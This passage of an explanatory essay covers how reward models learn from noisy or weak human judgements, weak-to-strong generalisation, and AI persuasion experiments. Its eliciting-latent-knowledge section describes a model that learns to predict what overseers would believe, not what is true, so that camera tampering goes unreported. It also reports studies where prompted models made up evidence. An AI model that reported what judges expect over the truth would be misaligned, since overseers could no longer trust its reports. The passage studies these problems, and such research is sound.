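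When a formula has some accuracy but is less accurate than the judge it models, the lens model equation implies that C was positive, so the judge's departures from the formula contained useful information. This can happen by chance in a small study, and the Rorschach estimates covered only 30 profiles. But we would also expect it wherever people rely on information that a short list of scores leaves out.

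It is unclear whether experts gain less than novices. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the experts' confidence interval included zero. But in a smaller set of studies, corrected for measurement error, experts gained more than novices.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), an earlier and larger meta-analysis, found a similar overall effect across 259 task settings and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The average correlation with the right answer was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. Some of this advantage is probably an artefact of the laboratory. Most of the settings were experiments, many with only two or three pieces of information, and researchers often designed the task so that non-linear skill could not help, which meant the formulas lost nothing by leaving it out.

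The formula's advantage was larger when the outcome was predictable and the judge was inconsistent. It was smaller when judges had to work out the relevant facts for themselves instead of receiving them as a list. People judging a summary or a piece of advice have to work out the relevant facts themselves, so a linear formula based on a few listed features would be a poor substitute for a person reading the text.

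### From clinicians to reward models

A reward model works from the text itself and can learn complicated rules, so it can keep more of the judges' skill than Goldberg's formulas did. But a network with billions of parameters can also memorise individual choices, including the mistakes, which a formula with eleven weights fitted to 861 ratings could not do. The reward model removes noise only if developers stop it from fitting each choice exactly, for example by limiting training to one or two passes over the data.

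Noise can cancel across similar pairs of outputs even when each pair gets only one judgement. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of summaries, one summary leaves out the article's main point and the two are otherwise equally good. If judges choose the fuller summary 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when that summary scores about 0.85 higher. The reward model then predicts that the next judge has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, but the model itself always ranks the fuller summary higher.

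Suppose each judge picks the better output 70% of the time and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges then agree on 58% of pairs, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. A majority vote is right on 78% of pairs with three judges, 84% with five and 90% with nine. A model that pools thousands of such judgements could in principle do at least as well, provided it recognises what the pairs have in common.

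Testing the model against single judgements hides most of this improvement. A model that is right on 90% of pairs agrees with these judges on only 66%.

| Who chooses | Truly right | Matches one other judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of five judges | 84% | 63% |
| The model | 90% | 66% |
| A perfect chooser | 100% | 70% |

Each ten-point increase in real accuracy raises measured accuracy by four points. A developer who saw a measured accuracy of 66% might conclude that the model was mediocre when it was far better than any of its judges.

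The table also shows why a model can agree with a judge more often than another judge does. Two judges agree only 58% of the time because both make random mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes than the second judge will agree with the first more often. The limit on new comparisons is 70%, because nothing can predict the first judge's random mistakes in advance.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate accuracy from observed agreement. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model matched a judge's choice about 67% of the time, and so did a second judge. If the errors were independent and all pairs equally hard, the model and the judges would each have been right a little under 80% of the time. The assumptions probably do not hold exactly, since some pairs are much harder than others. This was also a harder test than Goldberg's formulas faced, because the model had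 trained on Reddit posts, not news.

Collecting several judgements per pair makes the test fairer. The model that is right on 90% of pairs would score 77% against the majority choice of five judges, instead of 66% against a single judge. Repetition is less useful in training, because the model can already pool judgements across pairs, and five judgements of one pair give no information about the next. Replacing the five votes with a single majority label also distorts the scores. If individual judges make a choice 70% of the time, it becomes the majority label 84% of the time, and the fitted gap nearly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.64. Keeping the individual votes avoids this.

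### How fast the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result about how quickly a fitted reward approaches the true one. Leaving out constants, the error is at most about

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that the reward depends on, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Four times as many comparisons halve the error, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. A reward that depends on more features needs more comparisons.

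The proof assumes that judges choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, so only the weights must be learned. For a language model, this would mean training only the last layer. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

"True" here means the reward behind the judges' choices. If every judge slightly overrates confident prose, that reward is too high for confident prose, and training on more comparisons brings the model closer to the same mistake.

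The bound also applies only to the kinds of difference that appear in the comparisons. If the two responses in every pair explained a joke equally well, even a million comparisons would leave the weight on that quality unknown. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new pairs that differ in ways the earlier comparisons covered poorly.

One constant in the full bound gets worse as the possible gaps between scores grow. A gap is easiest to measure when judges sometimes disagree. If they choose A over B every time, we cannot tell from the data whether A leads by 5 points or by 50. Some random error therefore helps measure the size of a gap, even though it makes each choice less reliable.

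Developers can get more information from each judge by asking for a ranking of several outputs. For InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with human feedback, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to those. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when data is plentiful. The lists have to stay short because people struggle to compare more than a handful of things at once.

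A small error on the pairs that judges compared does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Random error can disappear from most of the scores but remain in those of outputs that the comparisons cover poorly, and the policy may pick one of these because its score is too high by chance. A cautious version that lowers the scores of such outputs approaches the best choice as comparisons accumulate.

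### Giving more weight to better judges

The basic method treats all judges as equally reliable, which they aren't. If a panel has one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, all with independent errors, a simple majority is right on 79% of pairs. Using only the best judge's answers would raise that to 90%.

According to probability theory, when judges are independent, a judge who is right with probability p should get a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 for the best judge here, 0.41 for each of the other four, and zero for someone who tosses a coin. The other four have less weight together than the best judge, so the best judge always decides.

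A reward model can use the same idea by giving each judge a reliability, usually written β, that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a gap of 1, a judge with β = 2 chooses the better output 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 does so 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses. The choices of judges with a low β then have less effect on the fitted scores.

A person may be good at judging one part of a task and bad at another, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let reliability depend on the question as well as the judge. They trained agents on comparisons from four simulated judges, each reliable about a different range of behaviour. Asking the most reliable judge each time, instead of one at random, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 for a simulated walking robot. It also raised the average from 396 to 756 for an agent balancing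 a pole on a cart, but the size of this second gain is uncertain because the results varied so much between the five runs.

The algorithm in that experiment was given each judge's reliability. With real people, developers have to estimate it, which they can do without knowing the correct answers if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 66% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. If all three do better than chance and find all pairs equally hard, their accuracies must be 90%, 70% and 60%. Judge 1 must be the most accurate because the other two agree with judge 1 more often than with each other.

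That calculation depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. Judges who make the same mistakes also agree with one another, so the method would treat them as reliable and give them more weight. Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best clinicians without using the diagnoses and didn't find one. Their accuracy was unrelated to how consistently they followed their own formulas. Agreement with the panel was only a partial guide, because formulas copied from clinicians who disagreed with it were either much better than average or much worse. Weighting by agreement would probably have reduced the influence of the best clinicians as well as the worst.

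### Human and simulated judges in control tasks

Much of the evidence on noisy feedback comes from simulated judges, which make only the errors that researchers program into them. Real people may make errors that are harder for a model to remove. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

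Kharyal and colleagues ran a small test with eight participants and two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Participants rated clips of behaviour one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and gave 100 ratings for each robot they judged. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each person's ratings, trained agents on these models, and measured the agents by the tasks' built-in rewards.

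The human ratings were inconsistent. Participants used from 4 to 12 grades, some used a grade only once, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in reward. Yet agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings that followed the built-in reward without error. This matches what Christiano and colleagues found with comparisons on their simulated robots.

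The result is consistent with the idea that fitting removes random error, but it isn't a clean test. Some differences between people's ratings and the built-in reward may have been reasonable preferences about how a robot should move rather than errors, and only eight people took part. Each reward model was also trained on one person's ratings, so the result doesn't reflect any averaging over people. If a participant had consistently misjudged the robots, the model would have learned that misjudgement from the 100 ratings, so the good results suggest that people made few such mistakes that mattered on these two tasks. In both tasks, an onlooker can see whether the robot is succeeding, which is much less true of judging a legal argument or a medical answer.

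## What a pretrained model adds to weak labels

The formulas fitted to Goldberg's clinicians copied the wrong weights the clinicians shared, because the formulas' only information about quality was the clinicians' ratings. A reward model built on a language model starts with far more information, because it has learned to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining) before it is trained on any comparisons. That text includes textbooks, corrections and disputes between experts. The model may already represent something close to target quality, in which case the judges' choices only have to identify that representation.

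Suppose laypeople compare 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. In 800 pairs the worse answer has a fault they can see, and they choose correctly. In the other 200 the worse answer reads well but gives a wrong dose, and they choose it. The rule "prefer the medically accurate answer" matches 800 of their choices, while "prefer the longer answer" might match 550. If these are the only two rules the pretrained model represents, training will favour accuracy, and the reward model will also choose correctly in the other 200 pairs. Averaging the laypeople's choices would not correct these errors, because they all make them.

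But a capable model may also represent a third rule, "prefer whatever a layperson would choose", which matches all 1,000 choices. Which of these rules a reward model learns largely determines how far it can correct its judges' shared errors.

### Small models in the place of human judges

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI using small language models in place of people. They fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels, then used it to label new examples. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student becomes more accurate than the small model that supervised it.

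They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. It would have recovered none of that gap if it had copied its supervisor.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The student models outperformed their supervisor models in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

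| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Larger share recovered |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Smaller share recovered |
| Reward modelling on ChatGPT comparisons | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

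Reward modelling did worst, and Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. Random noise in the human comparisons is not enough to explain it. If the noise is evenly spread, it shrinks the student's measured gain and the measured gap in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

Part of the explanation may be that "correct" here means "what the human judges chose". The ceiling model could learn the judges' quirks from their choices and score higher as a result, while a student trained on a small model's labels had less chance to learn them. Some of the missing 90% might then be human taste rather than good judgement, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also can't show a reward model surpassing people, because a student that corrected a human mistake would be marked wrong.

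Burns and colleagues improved on plain fine-tuning, though no method worked in every setting. On the language datasets, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

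Training the large model first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences between responses, did help there, adding roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

### How labels can teach more than the labeller knows

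Suppose a supervisor that can recognise dogs only by their faces labels a set of photographs. Many of the photographs it labels correctly show both a face and a tail. A student that can also recognise tails will learn that they go with the label "dog", so it will correctly label a dog seen from behind, when the supervisor would have to guess.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a mathematical version of this, with easy signals that both models can learn and hard signals that only the student can. The student learns the hard signals from the weak labels only if enough examples contain both kinds. In the medical example, laypeople's choices could teach a reward model to penalise wrong doses if answers with wrong doses also tended to have faults that laypeople notice. If wrong doses appeared only in well-written answers, the choices would teach the model to favour them.

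The student's accuracy also depends on when training stops. With plenty of data, the student in this analysis can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training it until it fitted every label, its error rate returned to roughly the supervisor's.

The language models behaved similarly. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. After plain fine-tuning, students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they had copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more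 capacity to copy them.

Another of their experiments suggests that weak labels can bring out knowledge that the student's own answers don't fully show. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers on some of the language tasks. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student itself.

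### Newer results on preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the reward-modelling test on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used Llama and Qwen models, with supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. Each supervisor was trained on half of a dataset's preferences and then labelled the other half for its student.

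With plain fine-tuning, students beat their supervisors in 9 of 12 cases when tested on the dataset they had trained on, with results ranging from 4.9 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse. These results aren't comparable with the earlier 10%, because in three of the cases the ceiling model was less than half a point better than the supervisor, and dividing by such a small gap gives recoveries of hundreds of per cent.

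Students also beat their supervisors in most tests on the other datasets, often by several points, but they fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling, compared with 1.0 on their own dataset. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of this shortfall to the weak labels, so most of it seems to come from differences between the datasets. A reward model trained on one group's idea of helpfulness transfers imperfectly to another's, even when it learns from the original preferences.

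Their remedy was to penalise the student during training when its internal representations drifted from those of the pretrained model. This is relevant to the idea that the labels only need to point the student to what the pretrained model already knows. Students trained this way beat their supervisors on the training dataset in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. The penalty also raised one Llama student's lead over its supervisor from 1.5 to 8.2 points when the student was trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another.

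This fits the view that the pretrained model had the useful knowledge before it was trained on the labels, and that ordinary training damages some of it. But the penalty doesn't always work. A Qwen student trained with it on the same pair of datasets scored 2.6 points below its supervisor. Here too, the datasets' own preferences served as the correct answers.

### Which errors the student inherits

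*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time could train on labels from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. This is possible if the student gets some questions right that the supervisor gets wrong. If the supervisor were right on every question the student got right, their correct answers together would cover only 70% of questions. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88%, which leaves plenty of room for the student to reach 75%.

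Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a guarantee. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and call the difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's the misfit. Their result is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which measures how far the student is from copying the supervisor. The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. If every scoring rule the student could learn is a point on a flat sheet, the truth is also on the sheet and the supervisor is above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the supervisor, which is directly below it. Truth, student and supervisor then form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the supervisor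 to the truth. Error and misfit are squared distances, so the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is 3.

Suppose a judge is harsher on Mondays and also overrates confident prose. A student model that is given only the text can't detect which day the judge scored it, so it doesn't learn the Monday harshness. It does learn to overrate confident prose as much as the judge does, because that confidence is detectable in the text.

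The guarantee requires that the student can represent the truth and that training finds the closest fit. The set of rules the student can learn must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two learnable rules is learnable too. The set is convex if developers train only the model's last layer, but generally not if they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the kind of loss used for classification and partly relaxes the convexity condition.

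In this theory, greater capability helps a student by letting it represent the truth, but it can also let the student represent its supervisor's mistakes. A student that can represent everything its supervisor does, including the errors, ends up with a misfit of zero, and the guaranteed gain disappears.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a developer with no correct labels may be unable to tell whether training a student will help. In the paper's example, each input has three features, u, z and v, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The student can represent u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives every input the score 2u + z + v. A student trained on those scores learns 2u + z.

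The true score is either ½u + v (world A) or −½u − v (world B). Because the features are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients. In world A, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5 on u and by 1 on z, and is correct on v, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student has lost the v term, which was correct, so its error is 1 higher.

| | World A | World B |
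|---|---|---|
| True score | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | +3 |

In world B the supervisor had v backwards, so losing it is an improvement. The developer should use the supervisor directly in world A and train the student in world B. But the inputs, the supervisor's scores and the student's scores are identical in both worlds, and so is the misfit, which is 1. No amount of unlabelled data can settle the question. (The guarantee from Charikar and colleagues doesn't apply because this student cannot represent the true score.)

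Adding another supervisor doesn't help. Supervisor 2 gives the score −2u + z − v, and the best mixture for training a student puts 5/8 of the weight on supervisor 1 in world A but 3/8 in world B. The student's error is 2 if the developer uses the best mixture for the actual world, and 3 if the developer uses the other world's mixture. Splitting the weight equally gives an error of 2.25 in either world, which is the lowest worst-case error any mixture can achieve.

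With a single trusted, noise-free label, the developer could tell which world they are in, because the true scores in the two worlds have opposite signs on every input.

In practice, trusted labels contain some noise and problems have more than two possibilities, but the number of labels needed can still be small. When several supervisors are weighted against one another, the expected added error from choosing the wrong weights is inversely proportional to the number of trusted labels. It rises with the number of unresolved differences between the supervisors' students, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on how many features the student represents, so a few labels can be enough to choose between supervisors even when they would be far too few to train a large model from scratch.

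Li and Cai argue that an accurate supervisor isn't necessarily a useful one, which matters when developers choose judges. They describe two sets of supervisors with the same average error of 5, one of which produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. Experts who share a bias that the model can represent might be worse teachers than less accurate people whose mistakes it filters out. It is unknown how often this happens in practice, because the analysis covers only linear students and the experiments use synthetic data.

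### Using trusted labels to sort the rest

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a dataset with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a weak supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They then apply the network to a different dataset without known answers, and train the student only on the labels the network scores as most trustworthy.

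For general-knowledge questions, the known answers came from one benchmark, and the researchers tested the students on five others. For mathematics, they moved from easier problems to harder ones, and the supervisor solved only 4.3% of the competition problems in the final test.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
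|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

In five of eight general-knowledge comparisons, students trained on filtered labels showed no statistically significant difference from students trained on correct labels. They did better in one and worse in two. Filtering made a large difference for OLMo2-13B and a small one for the Qwen students in the table.

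These students were far ahead of their supervisors before training began, so most of what they knew didn't come from the labels. By the measure that Burns and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B would have recovered about 96% of the general-knowledge gap even from unfiltered labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues more sensibly measure recovery from the untrained student's score. By that measure, Qwen3-8B recovered 82% with unfiltered labels and 96% with filtered ones.

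The method would be hard to apply to human judges. It needs correct labels for a similar task, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. All the tasks it was tested on have answers that can be checked. It also uses the supervisor's activations, which nobody can read in a person. A developer would have to rely on cruder signs of reliability, such as how long a judge took.

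Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, instead use agreement between labellers to judge which labels are reliable. They train a reward model to score individual steps of reasoning about biology, such as whether suppressing one gene affects the activity of another. Several automated labellers judge each step, and the method sorts the labels by whether the labellers agree on that step and on similar ones. Chan and colleagues report competitive performance from fewer labelled steps. However, their labellers had access to the correct final answer, which is a kind of trusted label. Without it, agreement would be a weaker guide because labellers can share the same mistakes.

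### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

The main reason to doubt that this will work with human judges is that the model may learn the rule "prefer whatever a layperson would choose". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which people can see only through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any plan, including one in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft.

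Developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train a part of it, the reporter, on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. A reporter could get all of these cases right in two ways. A "direct translator" puts what the AI represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match in training but differ once someone tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect.

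If people's answers in training are always right, the data favours neither reporter, but any mistake favours the simulator, which reproduces it. Human judges make many mistakes on hard-to-specify tasks, so a reward model's training data favours the simulator. In the medical example, the 800 correct choices fit both rules equally well, and the 200 wrong ones all favour predicting the layperson. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead would raise the number of wrong choices to 2,000. More data of the same kind therefore favours copying more strongly, which is one reason why stopping early can help.

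Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for methods that work even in the worst case, and point out that nobody has shown that this one does. They don't claim that training will necessarily produce the simulator. What a network learns depends on how easy a rule is to learn as well as how well it fits the data. If medical accuracy is easy for the model to represent and laypeople's blind spots are hard, the model may well learn to judge accuracy first, after a moderate amount of training. A reward model could also combine the two, for example by judging doses correctly while copying its judges' preference for confident prose.

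Trusted labels can distinguish the two rules, but only on pairs that ordinary judges get wrong. If pharmacists checked ten random pairs from the medical example, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that the laypeople got wrong. If laypeople were wrong on only 1% of pairs, the pharmacists would need to check about 230 for a similar chance. Developers would also have to keep these labels separate or give them extra weight, because two or three corrections would have little effect if mixed in with 1,000 ordinary choices, 200 of them mistaken.

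A reward model could also pass every such check by predicting what a pharmacist would say. It would be a much better judge than a model that predicts what laypeople would say, but it would still be limited by the pharmacist's judgement.

### How far the results carry over to people

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is, partly because a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard for the student to copy. Predicting pretraining text rarely requires knowing how a much smaller model gets things wrong, but it often requires knowing how people react, because reviews, comments and arguments are full of their reactions. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in these experiments, but that trend could reverse with human judges, because more capable models are better at predicting what people will say.

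The student models may also have seen the tasks before. Text written by people contains human-level answers to many of the questions in these datasets, so the labels may only have drawn out what the model had already learned from that text. Pretraining text would not contain better-than-human judgement in the same way. Burns and colleagues partly address this with a computer vision experiment, in which a student trained on images without labels went on to perform much better than AlexNet, the older and weaker network that supervised it.

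Human judges also have advantages over the small models. They can look things up, discuss difficult cases and follow instructions. Better supervisors generally produced better students on the language datasets and in chess. A professional editor supervising a language model may also be much closer to it in ability than the smallest models were to GPT-4.

Reward models probably correct some human errors in this way, especially errors that are irregular or have little to do with anything the model represents. The experiments don't show how many, and their percentages aren't estimates for people. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. Sandwiching with adult non-experts would also help if researchers looked only at the pairs the non-experts got wrong and checked whether larger models agree with the experts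 more or less often than smaller ones.

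## Tasks where people's reactions are the goal

Sometimes designers want only a particular human reaction, such as a reader enjoying a story or a voter changing her mind. The measured reaction is then the quality they want, so the reward model only has to predict how people will react. When the aim is medical accuracy, however, a reward model that learns to predict what a layperson would choose has learned the wrong thing.

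These tasks are the best suited to learning from people, because people's reactions can't be wrong in the usual sense. An audience can't be mistaken about whether it laughed at a joke. Measurement can still go wrong, for example if people claim to agree out of politeness, but people mainly err in predicting how others will react. A campaigner choosing between two leaflets is guessing, and a model trained on thousands of measured reactions might guess better.

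### A reward model for persuasion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on reactions of this kind. Across three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. They rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final support between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

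The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. The researchers cut each conversation off at every turn and trained the model to predict, from the conversation up to that point, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. The model also learned to predict the participant's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting. It learned from measured changes in attitude instead of judges' choices between pairs of outputs.

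In the later experiments, the researchers used the reward model for best-of-n sampling, with 12 or 20 candidate replies to each message. They did not use its scores to train the policy.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with openly available Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with models already trained extensively by their developers | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
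| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

The reward model helped the smallest model most. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Choosing among a model's own replies worked better than imitating past successful conversations, which added little or nothing.

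Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller for the developers' own models because those models' candidate replies were more alike. Even a perfect reward model gains little from choosing among 20 nearly identical replies. The large difference between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own training, whose methods are not public, so we can't tell how much human feedback contributed.

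These experiments show that a reward model can make an AI system more persuasive. They included no human persuaders, so they don't show whether a reward model can make a system more persuasive than people.

### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check the factual claims in the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. With the Llama models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With the developers' models, it reduced the share by 1.2 points in one experiment and 0.3 in another, and neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero.

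Other changes reduced accuracy much more. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its accuracy was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. There was a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the reward model accounted for only a small part of it.

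Conversations with a larger number of factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. With the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point gain. It was probably also selecting for something else, though the study doesn't establish what.

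False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models making many claims may run out of reliable facts. The reward model mainly scored replies on persuasiveness, so an inaccurate reply could still score well.

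### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

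| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had a fair chance to do well. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

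Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters. It therefore wasn't clearly better than they were at choosing what to say in 50 words. Speed is a real advantage in text conversations, where persuaders can write as quickly as they like, but it is different from having a better sense of what persuades people.

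AI also outperformed human canvassers at raising donations. In a separate experiment, participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

None of these results is evidence for reward modelling in particular. Hackenburg and colleagues used existing models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and describe prompting them but not training a reward model for persuasion. Developers may well have used human feedback to train those models as general assistants, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that feedback from that of pretraining or anything else. Measured reactions did help in a simpler way. For the attitude experiments, the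 researchers chose the prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

Together, the two sets of experiments make it plausible that a reward model could help an AI system out-persuade people. Systems can already do so without one, and a reward model has made several systems more persuasive. But nobody in these studies tested a system with a reward model against human experts, and the small gains for the developers' models suggest that a reward model might not add much.

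### Fiction, and whose reaction counts

Writing stories is another task where a reader's preference can be the goal. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers compared excerpts by AI models with excerpts by writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Some models received only a prompt with examples or instructions, and others were fine-tuned on a particular author's work. Readers judged the quality of the writing and how well it matched the author's style.

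The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the human excerpt. Some of the figures are calculated from differences reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*

| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Style, prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human writing and lay readers were roughly evenly split. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to recognise AI text.

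*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same reversal from a similar comparison. After a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, MFA-trained readers had an estimated 58% chance of preferring the AI excerpt for quality and a 74% chance of preferring it for style. For college-educated general readers, the estimates were 70% and 80%.

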